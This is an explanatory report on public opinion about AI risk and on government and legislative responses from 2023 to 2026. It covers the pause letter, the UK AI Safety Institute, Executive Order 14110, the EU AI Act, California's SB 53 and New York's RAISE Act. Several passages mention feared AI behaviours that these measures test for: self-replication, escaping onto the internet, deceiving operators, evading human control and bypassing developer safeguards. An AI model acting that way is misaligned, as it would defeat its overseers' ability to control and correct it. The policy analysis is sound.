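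AI also ranked low against other dangers in 2023, when Public First asked people about seven threats over the next 50 years. Although 56% said they were worried about AI, it ranked sixth for worry and last as a risk to civilisation. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* concludes from earlier research that most people worry more about AI's tangible problems, such as job losses, than about extinction. These views may have changed since, but the low salience of AI in 2026 suggests that the ranking has not reversed.

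Surveys can also measure how firm the fear is by asking how often people think about it. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. The share who worried at least "a fair amount" was 29% in April 2023 and 32% that June. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024), which surveyed 4,890 adults, found that it had reached 41% by summer 2024. A majority still worried only a little or not at all. This series shows a gradual increase between ChatGPT's first months and 2026, when Pew's measure of general concern was flat.

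People's estimates of the risk of extinction are not at all firm. In Public First's poll of March 2023, the median estimate was a 1% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction within a hundred years. In June, Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under three months. Public First offered six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest, and people who have never thought about a probability tend to choose an answer near the middle of the list.

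In a survey by Public First, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI laboratories aimed to create superintelligence, and just 23% thought that trying to do so was a good idea. People who know little about these aims could become more worried as they learn more, or less worried if they hear good counterarguments.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested how people's views changed after they heard the case for fear in person. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University in March 2026. Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Audience members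 answered the same survey questions before and after the event, including how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, mainly because each band is 20 points wide. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and six gave a lower one.

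Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if newcomers had no settled opinion.

The audience was far from typical, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. An audience that came to hear about something else might have changed its views more, because it would include more newcomers, or less, because it would be less willing to believe him. Kestin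 and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later, so the newcomers may have returned to their earlier views.

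## What did governments do in the first year after ChatGPT?

In the year after ChatGPT's release, fear of losing control of AI led Britain to hold an international summit and set up a testing institute, and probably helped shape an American order on large models. Italy suspended ChatGPT sooner, but to protect personal data. Fear of job losses led to studies and guidance in the United States and to very little in Britain or Italy.

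For the first four months governments hardly reacted. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the U.S. House of Representatives, introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT at his request, urging Congress to pay attention to AI. The European Union went on negotiating the AI Act it had proposed in 2021, and China had not yet published its rules for chatbots. In the last ten days of March, campaigners called for a pause in AI development, Britain published a plan for light regulation, and Italy ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT.

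### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter that went much further than its mild letter of 2015. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

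More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, also signed. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

The letter's signatories raised both fears, asking "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" But nearly all of their requests were about control. They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, outside audits, and public money for safety research. Only their last request, for institutions to deal with "dramatic economic and political disruptions", could help workers, and even there they singled out the threat to democracy.

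The proposed six-month pause would have done little for workers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so an employer could have kept replacing copywriters with ChatGPT.

The main request was also hard to turn into law. The signatories gave no way to measure how powerful a system was, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing its training had taken. In its answers to questions, the institute referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different standard, because a better-trained smaller model can be more capable. No government imposed a moratorium, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk was setting up his own AI company that spring, which gave critics a reason to doubt the signatories' motives.

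Governments came closer to meeting the letter's less famous requests. By November 2023 the United States had ordered companies to report on large models and computing clusters, and Britain had a state body dedicated to AI safety. Officials could have arrived at these ideas without the letter, so this is only weak evidence that it influenced them.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had helped to develop neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on the brain that underlie ChatGPT, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023 Hinton, then 75, revealed that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter, but he thought companies should not build larger systems "until they have understood whether they can control it", according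 to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). Some people took his departure as an attack on Google, but he denied this in a post, writing that the company had "acted very responsibly" (reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023).

Besides superintelligence, he feared that fake text and pictures would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, and that "bad actors" would misuse AI. On jobs, he said that AI takes away drudge work and "might take away more than that". He also thought computers might soon come up with ideas for improving themselves, the first step of the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described in 1965.

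Hinton's new timetable was the most important thing for governments. He told CBS in March that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In 2016, American officials had justified doing little partly by saying that such machines were at least decades away. That answer was harder to give once a founder of the field had stopped believing it. But a minister who accepted Hinton's new estimate could still leave the problem to a successor, and LeCun continued to say in public that the fear was misplaced.

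### A Senate hearing about two different fears

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, began by playing a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2023). The text, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), was about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", and much of the hearing was about not repeating that mistake. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said AI would affect elections, jobs and security (Fortune, 2023).

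Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had written years earlier, which said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and said that the effect on jobs was his own biggest long-term nightmare. Altman replied that he expected AI to have a significant effect on employment but thought there would be better jobs afterwards. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he was most afraid that his industry would do significant harm to the world. Blumenthal had moved from a warning about human extinction to a question about unemployment, so a senator who called for action on "the risks of AI" that spring could have meant either.

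Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). He proposed an agency that would license models above some threshold of capability and could revoke those licences. It would test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also endorsed independent audits. These measures address the risk of losing control of AI and would not protect jobs.

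Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred what she called "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, four senators supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and Republican Lindsey Graham. Congress did not create one that year.

### The extinction statement

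On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The charity's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun worked, did not sign.

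Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign the sentence because it committed them to nothing. It didn't call for a pause or a law, and it didn't mention jobs. It also left open how AI might cause extinction, so a scientist who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it alongside one who feared a superintelligence. This vagueness made it easier to collect signatures, but the sentence didn't propose anything for governments to do.

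The press release also presented that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll as evidence of "growing public sentiment", although a single poll can't show growth.

Both groups of campaigners compared AI researchers to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The Center for AI Safety quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March, the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) had pointed readers to the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which atomic scientists urged the American government in 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The government ignored them, but AI scientists found a more receptive audience in 2023, mainly in London.

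### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy was the first European country to block ChatGPT, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023). On 20 March 2023, a fault exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the fault (Garante, 2024). On 30 March, its president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law.

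*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not check their ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. The order stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

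OpenAI and the regulator met by video on 5 April, and six days later the regulator offered to lift the suspension. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, and correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan for more reliable age checks, and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media. Seven conditions were due by 30 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

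The legal case lasted much longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It found that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, so it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The reason was the GDPR's one-stop shop rule, under which a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act against it. The Garante began formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Garante then sent Ireland the part of the case it thought concerned a continuing violation and kept the parts about violations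 it thought had ended. The judge held that the Garante should have sent the whole case, because it had not yet made a final decision.

She relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. The board had written that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing violations, and she inferred from that word that it could also arise with finished ones. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, disputes her reasoning. Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case nobody can punish it. A company under investigation in several countries could then escape every pending fine by opening an office in one of them.

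The court had already suspended the fine in March 2025, and the Garante later removed its decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). An appeal was still possible after the judgment, but the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

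By the three tests of motive, Italy's suspension of ChatGPT had almost nothing to do with either fear. It passes the test of timing only because ChatGPT could not have been suspended before it existed. The regulator used a seven-year-old law. Neither its grounds for the suspension nor its nine conditions for lifting it mention unemployment or loss of control, and privacy and child safety explain all of them. The regulator had also blocked Replika, a much less capable chatbot, in February 2023, largely to protect children.

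Other European regulators had the same privacy law and did not block ChatGPT, so privacy alone may not explain the Italian decision. Publicity around ChatGPT probably made the Garante act faster, but that does not show that it acted out of fear. The Garante is also independent of ministers, some of whom disliked the block. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate.

### Britain changes course

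On 29 March 2023, the day before the Italian order, the British government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five general principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. The white paper mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence only in passing, as an example of something very harmful but unlikely that the government should monitor. The policy followed from the light-touch plan of July 2022, which predated ChatGPT.

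The British government's tone changed within about ten weeks. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the government's account. In early June, a week after the extinction statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He then appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI".

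In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction statement. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that he would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something the government did not yet fully understand. Before ChatGPT, British ministers had given much the same reason for waiting, but this time they also spent money on finding out more.

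The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", mainly through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

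The declaration doesn't use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", so a government could sign it without accepting that AI might end humanity. The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but they accepted no binding limits. But the signatories, including China and the United States, did agree in writing that people might fail to control AI, which no group of governments that large had done before.

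The participants were less united than the declaration suggests. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, argued for a broader idea of existential threats in a speech in London on the first day. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including British and American trade union federations, had already complained to Sunak that the summit marginalised the workers most affected by AI. The declaration mentions employment only as one of many areas in which people already use AI. After the summit, Musk told Sunak in a public conversation that there would come a point when nobody needed to work.

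At the Bletchley summit, the British government turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. The institute was to test how useful models could be to criminals and terrorists, how they could harm society, how strong their safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of them. To assess loss of control, its staff would look for signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to people's attempts to intervene. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, but the institute was not a regulator, and the government had no power to compel the companies or stop a release. The summit also commissioned a review of the science, led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

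The summit and the institute clearly pass the first two tests. Sunak's government planned both after the warnings of spring 2023, he named loss of control as a reason, and the institute checks models for the dangers he named. The third test is less clear, because he also wanted to make Britain the geographical home of AI safety regulation. National prestige explains well why he would hold a summit, but a summit on AI in medicine would have been just as prestigious and less alarming. National security is a stronger rival explanation. It would account for the checks related to weapons and hacking, but less easily for checking whether a model resists correction. Fear of losing control was therefore very probably one cause. Security later became more prominent, and in February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

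### Executive Order 14110

In the United States, President Biden's White House began with unenforceable promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to have outsiders test their models before release, including for the ability to copy themselves.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it usually can't impose new duties on companies unless an existing law allows it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and investigate industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Department of Commerce when they were training, or planning to train, a sufficiently large model.

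The order measured a model's size by the number of basic calculations, or operations, used to train it, which partly solved a problem the pause letter had left open. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, about five times what outside researchers estimated for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in less than 12 days, but it would take longer in practice because clusters never run at full speed.

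The threshold is useful because a company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let companies build equally capable models with fewer calculations. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to update the threshold.

Different provisions had different motives, so one verdict on the whole order would be misleading.

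| Subject | What the order required | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Companies report results, including on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication | Security and fear of losing control |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Companies report who holds them and how they prevent theft | Security |
| Foreign customers | The Department of Commerce proposes a rule that cloud companies report foreigners who train large models | Security |
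| Workers | Officials study job losses and publish guidance for employers | Fear for jobs |

The safety tests are the hardest to classify. The order covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples: helping amateurs to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The third is almost exactly loss of control, and an official who worried only about foreign armies would have had little reason to include it. But the legal authority for the reporting duties came from a defence law, so Biden's lawyers had to present them as a matter of national defence. Even an official who mainly feared losing control would have had to write about security. Security therefore probably outweighed that fear by less than the text implies.

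Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and had learned how AI could clone a voice. Biden had also recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an out-of-control AI, and Reed said it had given the president more to worry about.

The provisions on workers in Biden's order pass all three tests of motive but required little. The president's economic advisers had to report on how AI might affect the labour market, and the Department of Labor had to examine whether existing programmes could support people who lost their jobs to it. The department also had to publish good practice on job losses, working conditions and the monitoring of staff, which employers could ignore. Nothing in the order went nearly as far as the recommendations of President Johnson's automation commission.

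President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. His party had promised to do so in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. The Department of Commerce had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports on large models but had not finished it. Public concern about AI had hardly changed since 2023. If that concern had been keeping the order in force, the order should have survived or at least been hard to revoke.

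### Why the responses differed

How quickly each government acted depended largely on the laws it already had. The Garante acted in ten days because the GDPR covered leaks of users' data and gave it the power to stop a company at once. Biden took longer and had to adapt a law from the Korean War. Sunak had no suitable law and did not want to write one, so Britain responded to the fear of losing control with a summit, a budget and a staff of testers.

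Fear of losing control of AI was strongest as a motive in Britain. In the United States, security was probably the stronger motive for the reporting duties, though fear of losing control also played a smaller part. In Italy, privacy and child safety were enough to explain what the country did. The fear that influenced governments was mostly that of scientists, company heads and the politicians who listened to them. Most Americans were already worried in January 2023 that AI could endanger the human race, but neither Congress nor the White House did anything about it for months. Britain changed course after Hinton's departure from Google, the meeting in Downing Street and the extinction statement.

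Before ChatGPT, the fear of AI taking jobs had been more influential than the fear of AI outsmarting humans, partly because governments could count the unemployed. But in spring 2023 American unemployment fell to 3.4%, the lowest in more than fifty years. Politicians would have had trouble identifying workers who had lost their jobs to AI, and neither Sunak nor Biden proposed a large programme for people who had not yet lost theirs.

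## Which AI laws came from fear of powerful AI, and which did not?

Fear of losing control of powerful AI clearly influenced California's 2025 law, New York's RAISE Act and one part of the EU's AI Act. It explains little of the rest of the EU's Act or of China's and Japan's laws, and at most one clause of South Korea's. Fear of job losses was not the main reason for any of these laws. The US federal government has passed no comparable law, and since 2025 it has repeatedly tried to override state laws.

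### The EU's rules before ChatGPT

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set requirements for others it called high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems had to test them, document them and design them so that a person could oversee them. These rules protect job applicants from unfair rejection but don't stop employers from automating jobs.

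The Commission mainly wanted to protect safety and basic rights, and to spare companies 27 different national laws. Article 1 of the final Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), still begins with the aim of improving "the functioning of the internal market".

The duties depended on a system's intended purpose, so it was unclear how to treat a program with no single purpose, such as a language model that can both write poems and rank job applicants. General-purpose models were not part of the first draft, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act.

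National governments noticed the gap well before ChatGPT. They negotiate EU laws in the Council, where a different country chairs the talks every six months. Slovenia's draft of 29 November 2021 left general-purpose systems out of the Act unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). France reversed this in May 2022 with a draft that covered general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses and gave their makers some of the duties. The stated reason, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), was "a fair sharing of responsibilities". Without this change, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have carried duties it could not fulfil, because it could not easily test that model.

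The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but national ambassadors had already approved the text in November. The EU had been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for at least six months before the release, so these early rules were not a reaction to ChatGPT. They had an ordinary commercial motive.

### "Systemic risk" enters in 2023

After ChatGPT, negotiators added the idea that a model could be dangerous in itself, whatever its intended use. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment and democracy. These risks reflect the Parliament's usual concerns more than a fear of machines escaping control.

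The tone changed in the autumn. In her annual speech to the Parliament in September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement from May. Spain, which then chaired the Council, worked on a compromise with extra duties for the most capable models.

France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach days before the final talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, partly because strict rules might hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) included a concession to them, exempting open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, from all but a few duties. The two sides reached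 a deal on the night of 8 December.

Under the final Act, the maker of any general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. The maker of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Algolia's *AI Act*, a searchable copy of the provisional agreement, a model falls into this group if technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order and low enough to cover GPT-4.

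The best evidence for the influence of fear is in the Act's preamble, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider. The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before the deal, so the drafters almost certainly took them from there. The preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. But it includes accidents, discrimination and false information too, so fear of losing control was one motive among several.

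Motives other than fear of powerful AI can explain much of the chapter on general-purpose models. Publishers wanted the copyright rules, and small firms wanted documents about the models they were building on. But these motives don't explain why a company should check whether its model could copy itself. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply is further evidence that fear shaped such duties. Under the code, makers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Fear of powerful AI is therefore strongly linked to the systemic-risk duties but only weakly to nearly everything else in the Act.

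### What the EU postponed in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and eased requirements for some kinds of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will now apply from August 2028.

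The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late and that the rules burdened business. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in regulation. The amendment also added bans that neither of the two fears explains. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that these bans, in force since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

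The systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. Europe therefore delayed the rules it had designed before ChatGPT and kept the ones it had written afterwards. The reason may have been practical. Only a few companies make the largest models, and they had a finished code of practice to follow, whereas thousands of firms were still waiting for the standards on high-risk systems. The delay does not necessarily mean that politicians cared more about powerful AI than about unfair hiring software.

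### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a company would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The company would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Independent auditors would have checked the company every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued it.

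The bill's text cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as reasons for the law, and referred to models "not properly subject to human controls". Its requirement to build in a complete shutdown closely reflects the fear of losing control of AI. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after both houses had passed it. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one might be just as dangerous if a hospital or a power company relied on it. This criticism was reasonable but probably not decisive, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The later law differs mainly in that it requires much less of companies.

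After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, to include most of these recommendations, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

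SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines such a risk in two parts, set out in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. And the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
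- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents, which include a loss of control that causes injury and a model deliberately bypassing its developer's safeguards.

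Wiener and Newsom acted long after the fear had risen, and the law explicitly mentions loss of control. National security could explain the clause on weapons, and perhaps the one on cyberattacks, but not the one on evading control. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. Since a terrorist has no access to a model that only the company's own staff can use, this duty makes most sense if lawmakers worried about what the model itself might do.

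SB 53 is strong evidence of fear, but it restrains companies fairly weakly. A company that publishes a modest plan and sticks to it has complied, and the state can't stop a release. Companies can still break the law, however. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating it when releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied this.

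### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, had the same dangers in mind as Wiener. The first version went further than SB 53 by forbidding companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

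Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature had promised to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers dropped the ban on risky releases and adopted most of California's definitions. They also replaced the threshold based on training cost with one of $500 million in annual developer revenue, and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

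Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them and can write further rules, so New York may be stricter than California in practice.

Fear of powerful AI explains why New York's bill existed, since its sponsors cited catastrophic harm and wrote duties to address it. Fear explains less of the final wording, much of which New York copied from California because companies wanted one set of rules for both states. It is therefore misleading to count the two laws as independent cases of fear leading to legislation. The same is true of Illinois, whose legislature passed a similar bill almost unanimously in 2026 and added a requirement for independent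 audits, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

### Washington tries to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, many politicians in Washington wanted to override them (preemption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had objected that AI posed serious risks, "especially to children" (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

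In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump then directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal grants from states with AI laws he considered burdensome. ABC News reports that Trump argued that having many different state rules was too risky in the race with China. This is also a fear about powerful AI, but the fear is that another country will have it first, and it leads to fewer rules.

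An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat depended on the courts. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's law concerns discrimination by algorithms, for example against women or ethnic minorities. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection, an argument that would be of little use against SB 53.

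In 2026 some members of Congress proposed freeing companies from state AI rules in exchange for accepting federal ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also covered skills training and teaching people about AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and this was about the closest it came to addressing the fear of job losses.

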